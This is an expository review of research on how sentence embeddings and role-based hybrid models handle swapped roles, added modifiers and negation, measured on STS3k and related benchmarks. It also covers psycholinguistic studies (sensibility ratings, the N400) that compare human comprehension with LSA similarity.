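In a double swap, two words trade roles, as in "The professor asked the student for help" and "The student asked the professor for help". In a quadruple swap, four words change roles, as when "The firm paid for the project with the new government" becomes "The new government projected increased pay for the firm". An added-modifier pair repeats a sentence with more detail, as in "The plane crashed in the desert" and "The cargo plane crashed in the rocky desert near the oasis at night". For an implicit negative, one could pair a sentence about a bank approving a loan with one about a bank refusing it.

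Fodor and colleagues recruited 523 people online and kept the 501 who passed their attention checks. Each person rated 110 pairs from 1 to 7, which gave about 20 ratings per pair. The split-half reliability, after Spearman–Brown correction, was 0.953 overall and 0.940 for the adversarial pairs. STR-2022 reaches about 0.91 with the same correction. A perfect model could therefore score about 0.97 on the adversarial pairs, so low scores there are not due to noisy ratings.

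The ratings partly measure word similarity, because Fodor and colleagues asked people to consider the individual words as well as the overall idea. They also told people to give a very low rating to any pair with a sentence that made no sense. Swapping words can produce strange sentences, so some of the low ratings for triple and quadruple swaps may reflect that strangeness rather than the changed roles.

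People rated pairs with added modifiers highest among the main types. On a scale where the average for those pairs is 1, pairs with a single changed element averaged about 0.6 and quadruple swaps about 0.4.

### The same models on easy and hard pairs

The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings. SentBERT and DefSent are transformers trained further to produce sentence vectors. SentBERT was trained on a large set of sentence pairs, and DefSent was trained to match about 100,000 words with their dictionary definitions. The hybrid compares sentences role by role.

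| Method | STS benchmark | SICK | STR-2022 | STS3k, ordinary | STS3k, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean vector | 0.689 | 0.597 | 0.612 | 0.800 | −0.291 |
| SentBERT | 0.836 | 0.804 | 0.821 | 0.866 | 0.145 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 0.835 | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.890 | 0.184 |
| DefSent | 0.812 | 0.785 | 0.779 | 0.868 | 0.494 |
| Hybrid | – | – | – | 0.652 | 0.647 |

On the three older collections, the mean vector scores respectably but trails the best transformer by 0.15 to 0.24. On the ordinary STS3k pairs, the gap is only 0.09. The adversarial pairs use the same kinds of sentences and were scored by the same raters, but on these pairs the mean vector's score falls below zero and the two strongest transformers' scores drop by about 0.7.

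The ranking of the transformers also changes. DefSent is the weakest of the three on all the older collections, including the STS benchmark, but by far the best on the adversarial pairs. Fodor and colleagues suspect that its training on definitions is the reason, though they can't say why that would help.

The mean vector's correlation is 0.800 on the non-adversarial pairs and −0.291 on the adversarial pairs. Over all 2,800 pairs it is 0.368, which on its own would suggest a weak but sensible method, but that figure depends on the share of adversarial pairs.

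### Why the mean vector's correlation is negative

Random scores would have a correlation of about zero with people's ratings. The mean vector's correlation is negative because it ranks two large groups of pairs in the opposite order from people. The two sentences about the professor and the student contain exactly the same words, so their Dice score and their cosine are both 1. The short plane sentence has five distinct words, all of which are among the eleven in the long one, so the Dice score is 10/16, or about 0.63. People generally rated pairs like the plane sentences higher than swaps like the professor and student pair.

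One can work out how bad this could get. The 914 swaps and the 679 pairs with added modifiers make up 92% of the adversarial pairs. Suppose the mean vector put every swap above every pair with added modifiers, people did the opposite, and the two orders were unrelated within each group. The earlier formula for a system that knows only the groups then applies with its sign reversed:

$$\rho = -\left(1 - \frac{(914^3 - 914) + (679^3 - 679)}{1593^3 - 1593}\right) \approx -0.73$$

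The actual figure of −0.29 is milder. The groups overlap in both sets of scores, and within a group the mean vector's scores may partly match people's ratings. Quadruple swaps often change the words as well as their positions, as when *project* becomes *projected*, so their word similarity can fall along with their ratings.

The mean vector's score is therefore negative because of the mix of sentence pairs. If Fodor and colleagues had left out the added modifiers, it might have scored around zero or slightly above, but it still would not have distinguished the words' roles.

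The same mix allows a shortcut in the other direction. A program that gave a high score whenever one sentence was much longer than the other would rate most pairs with added modifiers above most swaps, as people did. It could reach a clearly positive correlation without representing what either sentence means. The published comparison doesn't include such a baseline, so a moderate score on the adversarial part, such as DefSent's 0.494, doesn't prove that a model represents roles.

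### Comparing sentences role by role

The hybrid method, VerbNet-CN, never makes a single vector for the whole sentence. Instead, it works as follows:

1. A program labels the verb and the role of each phrase, using VerbNet, a database of English verbs and the participants they take.
2. The researchers correct the labels by hand and merge them into eight: verb, agent (who acts), patient (who or what the action affects), theme (another thing involved), time, manner, location and trajectory.
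3. For each role, the program averages the word vectors of the words in it, ignoring very common words.
4. It takes the cosine between the two sentences' vectors for each role. If a role has no match, the program can compare it with an unmatched role in the other sentence, such as an agent with a patient.
5. It averages the cosines, with a weight of 3 for the verb, 2 for the agent, patient and theme, and 0.5 for the rest.

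If $\bar{a}_r$ and $\bar{b}_r$ are the mean vectors for role $r$ in the two sentences and $\beta_r$ is the weight of that role, the score is

$$\text{sim}(A, B) = \frac{\sum_r \beta_r \cos(\bar{a}_r, \bar{b}_r)}{\sum_r \beta_r}$$

Suppose the cosine of *professor* and *student* is 0.6. In the swapped pair, the verb and the theme (*help*) match perfectly, but the agent and the patient each score 0.6. The weighted average is (3 + 1.2 + 1.2 + 2)/9, or 0.82, whereas comparing mean vectors would give 1.

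For the plane sentences, suppose *plane* and *cargo plane* have a cosine of 0.9 and the two locations have a cosine of 0.8. If we leave out the time, which has no counterpart in the short sentence, the score is (3 + 1.8 + 0.4)/5.5, or 0.95. The hybrid now ranks the two pairs as people would.

One weakness is that the penalty for a swap depends on how different the two participants are rather than how different the two events are. With a cosine of 0.9 for *cat* and *dog*, "The cat chased the dog" would score 0.94 against "The dog chased the cat", about the same as the plane sentences.

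Fodor and colleagues built another hybrid on Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a format that turns a sentence into a graph of its main event and the participants. An automatic parser produces the graph, and the program averages the similarities of the words in matching positions, weighting each position equally. The hybrid scored 0.631 on the ordinary pairs and 0.608 on the adversarial ones.

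Comparing structure without word vectors worked much worse. SMATCH, a standard measure of how well two AMR graphs match, scored only 0.029 on the adversarial pairs. Graph matching treats *serpent* and *snake* as different words, so it needs vectors to capture their similarity. AMRBART and S3BERT, two transformers that other researchers had trained with information from AMR graphs, also did badly, scoring 0.053 and 0.122.

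### Where the hybrid's advantage comes from

The hybrid's word vectors combine vectors learned from text with links from ConceptNet, a knowledge graph (a database of links such as "a dog is an animal"). Fodor and colleagues chose them because they had done best on tests of word similarity. Since the vectors include ConceptNet's links, the STS3k result is only weak evidence of how well a hybrid would do with vectors learned from text alone. But the mean vector in the table uses the same ConceptNet vectors, so the difference between −0.291 and 0.647 comes from sorting the words into roles, not from the knowledge graph.

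A more obvious worry is that the hand correction in step 2 gave the hybrid help that the transformers didn't have. Fodor and colleagues checked whether this mattered by having GPT-4 label the roles instead. The hybrid then scored 0.685 on the ordinary pairs and 0.627 on the adversarial ones, almost the same as before, so the hand correction evidently wasn't essential.

The low correlations of SentBERT and the OpenAI embeddings show that the cosine between two of these sentence vectors hardly reflects who did what. They can't show that transformers in general fail to work this out, because GPT-4 is also a transformer and the best scores in the comparison relied on its labels. The 2025 paper's wording sometimes goes further than these results support, as when it concludes that transformers "do not represent sentence meaning in the manner that humans do".

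The hybrid's weights also suit this collection. A pair with added modifiers keeps its verb, subject and object and gains details of time, manner and place, and the hybrid gives those details very little weight and the verb and main participants most of it. Fodor and colleagues took the larger weights from a separate pilot study of simple sentences and set the weights of 0.5 by intuition. They did not tune the weights to STS3k, and learning them from its ratings changed the results little. Still, the eight roles fit templated sentences much better than ordinary prose.

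Results on other text suggest the same limit. On the caption part of the STS benchmark, the VerbNet hybrid scored 0.565 and the mean vector 0.806. On STS3k's ordinary pairs, the hybrid scored 0.15 lower than the mean vector. Over all 2,800 pairs, DefSent scored 0.701 and the hybrid 0.672, so the claim that the hybrids outperform every other model holds only for the adversarial part. Fodor and colleagues present the hybrids as a simple baseline and don't suggest using them in place of transformers.

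Opposites are also a problem. The VerbNet hybrid did poorly on the implicit negatives, as one would expect from its method. If one bank approves a loan and another refuses it, the agents and objects match perfectly, and the vectors for *approve* and *refuse* are probably close, as with other opposites. If the verbs had a cosine of 0.7, the pair would score 0.87.

Knowing the roles in two sentences isn't enough to tell whether one entails the other. Most pairs with added modifiers are one-way entailments. For example, the longer plane sentence entails the shorter one. When roles are swapped, usually neither sentence entails the other or rules it out, since the professor and the student may well have asked each other for help. High ratings in the adversarial part therefore coincide with entailment more often than in the older collections. But the pairs have no entailment labels, and the hybrid's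 score is symmetric, like a cosine, so it can't show which sentence entails the other.

People's ratings do not follow logic exactly either. Putting a sentence in the passive lowered its rating by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the active and passive versions entail each other. Adding or changing a single modifier typically lowered it by about 0.2.

### Training on ordinary pairs only

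Fodor and colleagues fine-tuned SentBERT to test whether transformers could learn to match the ratings. When they split all the pairs at random into training and test sets, both SentBERT and the VerbNet hybrid reached correlations of 0.8 to 0.85. When they trained the models only on ordinary pairs and tested them on adversarial ones, SentBERT's correlation rose from 0.17 to about 0.4, while the hybrid's fell from 0.65 to 0.57.

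They also compressed each model's sentence vectors to eight numbers, to match the hybrid's eight roles, and trained small neural networks on top. When the pairs were split at random into training and test sets, the transformers began at 0.2 to 0.3 and reached 0.7 to 0.8 once the networks were large enough. None of them learned to handle the adversarial pairs from training on the ordinary ones, and skipping the compression made little difference.

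SentBERT did fail to generalise, as the researchers conclude, but its training data gave it little reason to learn more than word similarity. On the ordinary pairs, word similarity alone has a correlation of 0.800 with the ratings, so "more similar words, more similar meaning" is a good rule to learn there. The random division, by contrast, makes the test too easy, because a model trained on hundreds of swaps can learn that the same words in a new order deserve a lower score.

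The researchers built roles into the hybrid, so it didn't have to learn from the data that roles matter. Its performance is a fair argument for building in structure, which is how Fodor and colleagues use it, but it is weaker evidence about what the sentence vectors contain.

### Swapped roles in other studies

Tests with reordered words are older than STS3k. In 2013, Bernardi and colleagues studied how word order and words like *the* and *every* affect paraphrase detection. In 2020, Yu and Ettinger found that transformers combined word meanings poorly once word overlap no longer helped. PAWS, a 2019 paraphrase dataset, contains pairs of sentences with high word overlap, and only some of the pairs have the same meaning.

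In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) automated such tests. Their program converts a sentence into an AMR graph, changes one thing in the graph and generates a new sentence from it. For example, it turns "The snake bites the tiger" into "The tiger bites the snake". A model passes if it puts the original closer to a true paraphrase ("A tiger is being bitten by a serpent") than to the altered sentence. The table shows how often 29 embedding models failed.

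| Change | Failures |
|---|---|
| Word replaced by its opposite | 31.0% |
| Negation added | 29.2% |
| Roles swapped | 20.8% |
| Detail removed | 10.3% |
| Word replaced by a broader one | 8.7% |

A failure rate of one role swap in five isn't directly comparable with a correlation of 0.145, because the two come from different tests. The difficulty of the role-swap test also depends on its paraphrases. Most models did well on the paraphrases that Li and colleagues took from PAWS, which share about 90% of their words. On those written by ChatGPT, which share about 40%, the best model, sentence-t5-large, scored 0.80 on a combined measure of accuracy, and the worst scored 0.34.

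The automatic filter may also have let through an unusual set of swaps. Li and colleagues kept an altered sentence only if a classifier was more than 90% confident that it contradicted the original. Two people who checked 200 of the results agreed that nearly all had changed their meaning. But a swap can change a sentence's meaning without contradicting it. For example, a snake biting a tiger doesn't rule out the tiger biting the snake.

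The 29 models' ranking on STS3k correlated only moderately (0.54) with their ranking on MTEB, a large collection of tests for embedding models.

*Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal representations of BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, all trained only to predict words, to see whether the models lose track of roles altogether or the information fails to reach the similarity score. The study starts from 94 sentences in which either person could plausibly be the one acting, such as "the lawyer saved the author". It compares each with its passive, "the author was saved by the lawyer", and with its reversal, "the author saved the lawyer".

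The models' internal vectors for the original sentence were closer to those for the reversal than to those for the passive. BERTScore had the same problem on SICK. However, some of the models' attention heads, the components that pass information from one word to another, reliably distinguished the person acting from the person acted on, whatever the grammar of the sentence. This information about roles has little effect on the overall vector.

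One reason may be that a large part of such a vector is close to a sum of word vectors. According to *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025), adding the vectors for *red* and *ball* predicts a transformer's vector for *red ball* nearly as well as the best learned formula, with BERT as an exception. This result for two-word phrases may not hold for whole sentences. But because addition gives the same result in any order, a sentence vector built similarly would change little when two nouns trade places.

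Training models to tell such sentences apart can make them worse at search. Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, fine-tuned four embedding models for search, with and without examples in which a small edit changes the meaning, such as reordered words, a negation or a changed spatial relation. The models trained with these examples ranked search results worse on new topics. Three scored 8 to 9% lower, and the fourth scored 40% lower.

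In return, the cosines for negations and spatial changes fell substantially, but reordered sentences still didn't separate cleanly from the rest. Ralev and colleagues, following earlier theoretical work, argue that this conflict is built in. If every text about dogs and men has to lie close to *dog* and *man*, little room remains to separate the dog that bites from the dog that gets bitten.

They propose using the cosine only to find candidates, then checking those with a program that compares individual words. A program called MaxSim, which works much like Bestgen's MeanMaxSim, improved the search rankings but gave the altered sentences almost perfect scores, because every word in a swapped sentence has a perfect match somewhere. A small transformer that takes the whole grid of word-to-word cosines as input rejected the altered sentences much more reliably. To detect a swap, a program has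 to use the positions of the matches.

Brain responses, like human ratings, may be a sensible target for models to match. For *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) scanned the brains of 30 people while they read 108 sentences. The sentences form six groups, each with variations on one base sentence, such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". For every pair of sentences, they compared the similarity of the brain responses with the similarity that each model predicted.

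Over all pairs, most of which have different words, AMR graphs did somewhat better than the other models, which did about equally well. The models differed more clearly on the 918 pairs within the groups. In the brain's language areas, the average correlation was −0.204 for the mean vector, −0.045 for the transformers, 0.047 for AMR graphs and 0.070 for the VerbNet hybrid. The researchers had predicted the order of the mean vector, the transformers and the hybrid. The differences between those three are statistically reliable, but even the best correlation is tiny.

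People's similarity ratings for the same sentences, which came from a separate group, had a correlation of about zero with the brain data on these pairs, so no model could closely match both. One reviewer of the study, commenting on a version titled *When word order matters*, also objected that transformer vectors may contain much besides the few structural contrasts in these sentences. A low correlation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model fails to encode the structure. The evidence from Denning and colleagues' attention heads fits this objection.

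### Negation in newer embedding models

STS3k has no explicit negation. Fodor and colleagues reasonably left it for later because it is especially hard to represent with vector models, so even a perfect score on STS3k would not show whether a model can represent *not*. In the test by Li and colleagues, adding a negation caused model errors more often than swapping roles did.

NevIR, a test for search engines, gives a sharper result. Each item has two contrasting queries that depend on a negation, and each query has one relevant document. A model gets credit only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries, so random guessing earns 25%. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* reports scores of 8.1%, 14.6%, 18.1% and 40.6% for four models. A model that ignores negation will prefer the same document for both queries and always get one wrong. The three scores below 25% suggest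 this behavior, much as the mean vector's negative correlation on STS3k came from consistently following the words.

Long sentences make the problem worse, since a single word changes little in a vector that summarises forty words. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with the sentence encoder SONAR. Two long sentences about research grants differ only in that funding "may be available" in one and "may very well be available" in the other, and their cosine is 0.96. Negating one of them raises the cosine to 0.98. The rise may be chance, since this is a single example, but the contradiction clearly didn't lower the score.

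Models that match text with sounds behave similarly. In *The Sound of Absence* (2026), both families of models tested, CLAP and WAVE-7B, placed a negated query slightly closer to its affirmative version than to a paraphrase of itself. In WAVE-7B, switching between affirming and negating a sound changed the vector only about 12% as much as switching to a different sound. When a query mentioned several sounds, changing which one it negated also made little difference.

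The word *not* does affect the vectors. For models that match text with images, *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) subtracts the vector for a concept from the vector for its negation. The difference is about 31% as long as the vectors themselves and points in a similar direction from one concept to the next, with an average cosine of 0.62. *Not* has a stronger effect than *without*, *lacking* or *no*. The paper attributes the problem with negation to cosine scoring, which adds up agreement over all dimensions, so the large part of the vector that represents the concept outweighs the smaller part that represents its absence.

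## Reading experiments that hold lexical association constant

Swapping words, as Fodor and colleagues did for STS3k, makes word overlap a misleading guide to similarity. Psychologists had earlier written sentences with equal LSA similarity to their context instead, and checked whether readers found them equally sensible. If readers don't, they must be using something that the LSA scores leave out.

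### Covering your face with a newspaper

Landauer and Dumais used the cosine between neighbouring sentences as a measure of a text's coherence. Glenberg and Robertson (2000), in *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, tried to separate the two. They wrote 18 short scenarios in which someone needs an object for a purpose. In one, Mike is walking through a freezing wind and has to cover his face, so he buys a ski-mask, a newspaper or a matchbook, depending on the version. A ski-mask is the usual solution, a newspaper is odd but would work, and a matchbook is useless. In another, a camper who forgot her pillow stuffs an old sweater with clothes, leaves or water.

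Twenty-four students rated how much sense each version made, from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible). The versions differ by only a word or two, so their mean vectors are almost the same, as are their cosines with the rest of the scenario. Glenberg and Robertson therefore also compared the word for the purpose (*face*) with the word for the object (*newspaper*).

A second experiment controlled for the possibility that the useless objects were simply strange. In one scenario, Kate is cleaning her kitchen, and she either reaches up with a broom to get gum off a tile or kneels to scrape beer stains off it. The first action makes sense with a ceiling tile and the second with a floor tile, so each object appears equally often in sensible and senseless sentences. Forty students took part, and each saw only one version of a given scenario.

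The third experiment used nouns as verbs. "She booked the leg" makes sense if a table wobbles and a pile of books is nearby, but not if a student late for class bangs her leg while looking for a textbook. *Book* is already a verb with another meaning, but other verbs, such as *magazined* (for swatting a fly), were new.

| Experiment and version | Cosine with the context | Cosine of purpose and object | Sensibility (1–7) |
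|---|---|---|---|
| 1: usual object | .43 | .25 | 6.3 |
| 1: odd but workable | .42 | .06 | 4.6 |
| 1: useless | .43 | .06 | 1.3 |
| 2: workable | .31 | – | 5.6 |
| 2: unworkable | .30 | – | 2.1 |
| 3: new verb, workable | .45 | – | 4.1 |
| 3: new verb, unworkable | .47 | – | 2.1 |
| 3: existing verb in a new sense, workable | .47 | – | 3.8 |
| 3: existing verb in a new sense, unworkable | .46 | – | 2.3 |

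The ratings for the first two experiments are averages over two groups, one that judged sense first and one that first judged how easy the scene was to imagine. Readers rated the workable uses 1.5 to 3.5 points higher than the unworkable ones, while the cosines for the two were practically equal. In the workable contexts, 96% of people's paraphrases of the strange verbs had the intended meaning, compared with 99% for ordinary verbs of this type.

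LSA did little better at predicting differences within each group of sentences. In the first experiment, neither cosine correlated reliably with the ratings. In the second, there was a correlation of .49 for the unworkable uses and none for the workable ones. In the third, sentences closer to their context in LSA tended to get lower ratings.

Glenberg and Robertson explain the results by affordances, the actions that an object makes possible for a particular body. On their account, readers imagine the newspaper, work out what one could do with it, and check whether that fits what Mike needs. Ratings of how easily people could imagine a scene did correlate strongly with ratings of how much sense it made (.90 to .96 in the first experiment). But someone who reasoned from facts about paper and wind, without imagining anything, would give the same answers. The experiments are therefore much better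 evidence that readers use information LSA lacks than that they do so by simulating actions.

### The replies from LSA and HAL

Glenberg and Robertson criticized HAL as well as LSA. HAL (Hyperspace Analogue to Language) builds its word vectors from counts of which words occur within ten words of each other, with closer neighbours counting for more. Curt Burgess, one of HAL's creators, replied in the same journal with *Theory and operational definitions in computational memory models* (2000). He objected that the experiments tested a model without giving it the relevant experience, and that they tested a theory of how knowledge is stored as if it were a theory of how people process sentences.

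The objection about processing is a good defence of HAL. Glenberg and Robertson acknowledge that Burgess had always presented HAL as a theory of word meaning that needed something more to handle sentences. They also never tested HAL directly, since all the cosines in their paper come from LSA. The defence is weaker for LSA, because Landauer had written that LSA could "represent and model the acquisition, representation, and combination of word meanings", and had used mean vectors to measure coherence.

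The objection that LSA lacked the students' experience is harder to settle. The students had handled newspapers for years, while LSA had 37,651 pieces of text. Glenberg and Robertson answer that *sweater* and *leaves* have their ordinary meanings in the scenarios, and that a theory of meaning has to cover new situations because people can understand them. That is reasonable, but a model with far more text might meet this demand.

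They also considered whether they had used LSA badly. In the two scenarios they checked, changing the number of dimensions from 50 to 419 altered the cosines a great deal but not their order. They doubted that training on other texts would help, since the sentences differ by so little. They compared two continuations of a sentence about classical conditioning, using a version of LSA trained on an encyclopedia. "The procedure is based on pairing two types of stimuli" had a cosine of .36 with the original sentence. Replacing *stimuli* with *Pavlov* made the continuation nonsensical but raised the cosine to .38.

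Their most ambitious claim is that no such model could ever succeed, however much text it was trained on. They compare it to a traveller who tries to understand a foreign sign using only a dictionary in that language, where each word leads to other words and never to the things they refer to.

Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, tested this by running neural language models on the 18 scenarios from the first experiment. They also collected new ratings from 123 students, each of whom saw only one version of a scenario. For BERT, they used cosines much as Glenberg and Robertson had. For all three models, they also used surprisal, which is $-\log_2 p$ for a word that the model gives probability $p$. A word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3, and less probable words have higher values.

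The BERT and RoBERTa measures didn't reliably separate the newspaper from the matchbook. GPT-3, a much larger model, gave the useless objects higher surprisal than the useful ones. It had learned from text alone, so text contains at least some of the information that LSA lacked. The argument from the foreign dictionary is therefore too strong as a prediction about what such models can do.

GPT-3 still fell well short of the students. Its surprisal explained 13% of the variation in their ratings of workable and useless objects, while whether an object was workable explained 34%. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and language models have improved greatly since then, so a current one might well close this gap.

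Jones and colleagues also describe an earlier attempt by Johns and Jones (2012), who combined word vectors with people's descriptions of what things look and feel like. The combined vectors ranked the objects as people did, with the usual object first and the useless one last. That suggests the missing information was partly perceptual, even though GPT-3 later learned some of it from text.

### Jill's sunburn and the N400

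Readers give sensibility ratings after they have finished the sentence and had time to think. They may not notice the problem with the matchbook until they are asked. Electrodes on the scalp can measure the brain's response to each word as they read it.

These experiments measure the N400, a negative wave in the brain's electrical activity that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. Cosentino, Baggio and colleagues (2017), in *The Time-Course of Sentence Meaning Composition*, trace it to an experiment by Kutas and Hillyard, in which *socks* produced a larger wave than *butter* at the end of "He spread his warm bread with". Less expected words generally produce a larger N400, even when the sentence isn't absurd. Researchers disagree on whether the wave reflects the effort of retrieving a word's meaning from memory or of fitting that meaning into the context.

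Earlier work found that people read a sentence about an event faster when the previous sentence describes its cause. For example, they read "The next day his body was covered in bruises" faster after a sentence in which Joey's brother punches him than after one in which his brother only gets angry. But *punched* and *bruises* are associated words, so readers could speed up without working out what caused the bruises.

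Kuperberg, Paczynski and Ditman, in *Establishing Causal Coherence across Sentences* (2011), removed this advantage. They wrote three versions of each three-sentence story, with the last sentence following closely, loosely or not at all from the first two. They used LSA to match the versions on how strongly the critical word in the last sentence is associated with the content words before it. In one example, all three versions end with "She had sunburn on Monday."

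| Link to the ending | First two sentences | Rated causal link (1–7) | Average LSA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | Jill had very fair skin. She forgot to put sunscreen on. | 6.37 | .16 |
| Loose | Jill had very fair skin. She usually remembered to wear sunscreen. | 4.79 | .15 |
| None | Jill's skin always tanned well. She always put on sunscreen. | 2.14 | .16 |

The ratings and LSA scores are averages over all 159 stories. In the loose version, the reader has to infer that Jill forgot the sunscreen this time. In a separate test, students answered questions such as "Why did Jill have sunburn on Monday?" They gave the missing step for 81% of the loose stories, even though they hadn't seen the version that states it. They said they didn't know or gave some other answer for 92% of the unconnected stories.

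Twenty-one people then read the stories while the researchers recorded their brain activity. The first two sentences appeared whole, and the last one appeared word by word. The N400 to the critical word was largest in the unconnected stories. It was smaller in the loosely connected stories, and at many electrodes its size was between those for the other two kinds of story. When the critical word ended the sentence, the N400 at electrodes along the middle of the scalp was as small in the loosely connected stories as in the closely connected ones.

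So the fit between *sunburn* and the events in the story had an effect less than half a second after the word appeared, and the LSA scores can't account for that. The three versions differ largely in words like *forgot*, *usually* and *always*, which LSA gives less weight to because they turn up in texts on every subject.

The task and pace encouraged participants to look for causes. They had to judge how easily the last sentence connected to the others, and they had 3.4 seconds for each of the first two. Kuperberg and colleagues suggest that faster or more casual readers might respond mainly to the associations between words. The experiment also doesn't show whether readers had already guessed that Jill would burn or made the connection when they reached the word.

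Cosentino and colleagues changed how well a word fit by changing the situation described before it. After a neutral context, *hang* in "She uses the funnel to hang her coat" produced a larger N400 than *pour* did in a sentence about pouring water. When the story described a funnel glued to the wall and a woman who wanted to hang up her coat, the N400 to *hang* shrank and the N400 to *pour* grew. Some of the drop for *hang* may come from the earlier mention of coats, but the association between funnels and pouring was the same throughout.

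Association also affects the N400, and it can override the effect of meaning. People asked "How many animals did Moses take into the ark?" often fail to notice that it should be Noah. Kuperberg and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Nieuwland and van Berkum in which words that made no sense in a story, but were closely associated with other words in it, produced no larger N400 than words that made sense. An N400 effect is therefore not proof of inference unless the experimenter has controlled the associations.

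### An inference that mean vectors can reproduce

In an experiment by Metusalem and colleagues, lexical association could have influenced the results. In one story, Elizabeth is standing at an intersection when a car runs a red light. The last sentence begins "A moment later, she heard a terrible" and ends in *crash*, *policeman* or *conductor*. Neither *policeman* nor *conductor* fits the sentence, but *policeman* belongs to the kind of event the story describes. When people saw the last sentence alone, both of these words produced a large N400. After the full story, the N400 to *policeman* was smaller.

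Uchida, Lair and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociable Neural Mechanisms for Human Inference Processing*, examined whether language models show the same pattern. They tested 22 static models, built with word2vec and GloVe, and 23 contextual ones based on BERT and RoBERTa. Let $c$ be the vector of the whole story including the last sentence, $s$ the vector of the last sentence alone, $r$ the event-related word (*policeman*) and $u$ the unrelated one (*conductor*). The inference score is

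$$I = [\cos(c, r) - \cos(c, u)] - [\cos(s, r) - \cos(s, u)]$$

The first bracket is the advantage of *policeman* over *conductor* given the whole story, and the second is its advantage given the last sentence alone. Suppose the two words' cosines with the whole story are 0.45 and 0.33, and their cosines with the last sentence are 0.30 and 0.28. The score is then 0.12 − 0.02, or 0.10. A positive score means the story made the event-related word fit better, as it did for the readers. Uchida and colleagues counted a model as successful if its scores over the 72 stories were reliably above zero.

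Nineteen of the 22 static models and all the contextual ones passed. A static model's story vector is the mean of the story's word vectors, so to pass, the model only needs words like *car*, *intersection* and *light* to lie closer to *policeman* than to *conductor*.

Static models that were better at telling related word pairs from unrelated ones also had higher inference scores, with a correlation of 0.88 across the models. Better training in general may explain some of this, but we would also expect it if the "inference" score measures association with a longer list of words. The N400 result could mean that readers imagined the accident and expected the police, or that the words brought *policeman* to mind without any such reasoning.

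A second task, from McKoon and Ratcliff, uses pairs of sentences that share many words. In one sentence, a debutante who owes her mother a letter picks up some paper and sits down. In the control sentence, the debutante has lettered in sports and often appears in the paper. People took longer to confirm that the word *write* wasn't in the first sentence than that it wasn't in the control, presumably because the first sentence had made them think of writing. The models' score was the cosine of *write* with the first sentence minus its cosine with the control.

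In the paper's results, 19 of the 22 static models scored above the threshold on this task too, although its abstract concludes that only contextual models succeed at it. Contextual models did better on both tasks, but the difference was one of degree. Static models did worse on the *write* task than on the accident stories.

Even that comparison needs care, because Uchida and colleagues scored each model by a *t* statistic, which grows with the square root of the number of items. With 72 accident-type stories and only 32 sentence pairs of the *write* type, the same effect per item would give a *t* 1.5 times higher on the stories. This doesn't explain why contextual models did equally well on both. But those models were also trained differently, in some cases on sentence pairs labelled for entailment, so their advantage may not come only from reading words in context.

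Uchida and colleagues propose that the static models resemble quick, automatic inference in people and the contextual models resemble deliberate inference. They leave testing this with brain recordings to later work. Jill's stories would be a harder test for their 45 models, because word associations, at least as LSA measures them, don't help there.

### What equal LSA scores leave open

Glenberg and Robertson, like Kuperberg and colleagues, chose their materials so that LSA scores would not distinguish the conditions. LSA's failure therefore follows from the design, and the finding is that readers do distinguish them.

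Kuperberg and colleagues also dropped 72 of the original 231 stories in the sunburn study because their ratings didn't separate the three versions clearly enough. This makes sense for a brain study, which needs strong differences, but it left the stories on which people disagree with LSA most. The gap between ratings of 6.37 and 2.14 therefore doesn't measure how large the disagreement is in a newspaper or a novel.

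The usual objects in the first Glenberg and Robertson experiment hint at what happens without matching. *Ski-mask* is closer to *face* than *newspaper* or *matchbook* is, and people also found the ski-mask most sensible. Across the three averages in the table, the cosine between purpose and object correlates at 0.76 with the sense ratings. Three points are far too few to estimate anything, but they illustrate how a benchmark with many items like the ski-mask and few like the matchbook could make LSA look like a good judge of sense. Researchers have found that LSA scores help predict how coherent people find natural texts, how fast they read pairs of sentences and how much they remember.

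Matching on LSA is also not the same as matching on association. LSA is a noisy measure, and it got about a third of the TOEFL synonym questions wrong. Suppose that, among all the pairs an experimenter might write, the sensible version has a stronger true association than the senseless one by $\mu$ on average, with variance $\tau^2$ from pair to pair. Suppose too that LSA measures this difference with an error of variance $\sigma^2$. If both vary normally, the true difference among pairs that LSA scores as equal is on average

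$$\mu \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$$

If measurement error is as large as the real variation in association, half of the original difference remains after matching. Newspapers may be more closely associated with covering things than matchbooks are, in ways that a table of 37,651 texts is too small to show. This difference could be part of what GPT-3 picked up.

The leftover association is unlikely to fully explain the results. In Kate's kitchen, the same two tiles appear in both the sensible and the senseless sentences, and a rating gap of 3.5 points seems too large to come from small errors in LSA alone. Still, anyone repeating these experiments should match the sentences on several models, including a large contextual one, and report any remaining difference in association.

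Neither of the two matched studies was designed to measure how often association misleads in ordinary reading. That would require a sample of ordinary text. For example, a researcher could draw neighbouring sentences at random from books and news, have people rate how well each sentence follows from the one before, and count how many of the poor fits have high association scores.

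## Testing entailment, which holds in one direction only

The reading experiments tested whether one sentence makes sense after another. Entailment is stricter and has a direction, which a symmetric score like the cosine can't show. Ordinary test sets rarely reveal this limitation, and Bestgen's symmetric program did well on SICK's entailment labels despite it. To find out whether word statistics contain information about direction, researchers needed scores that change when the two words or sentences are swapped, and test pairs on which a symmetric score must fail.

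### Contexts inside contexts

Tests of entailment usually start from the distributional inclusion hypothesis. If *dog* entails *animal*, people should be able to use *animal* wherever they use *dog*, so the contexts of *dog* should be among the contexts of *animal*. *Distributional Inclusion Hypothesis for Tensor-based Composition* (Kartsaklis and Sadrzadeh, 2016) illustrates this with three sentences: "a boy runs", "a person runs" and "a person sleeps". *Boy* occurs only with "runs", while *person* occurs with both "runs" and "sleeps", so the entailment goes only from *boy* to *person*.

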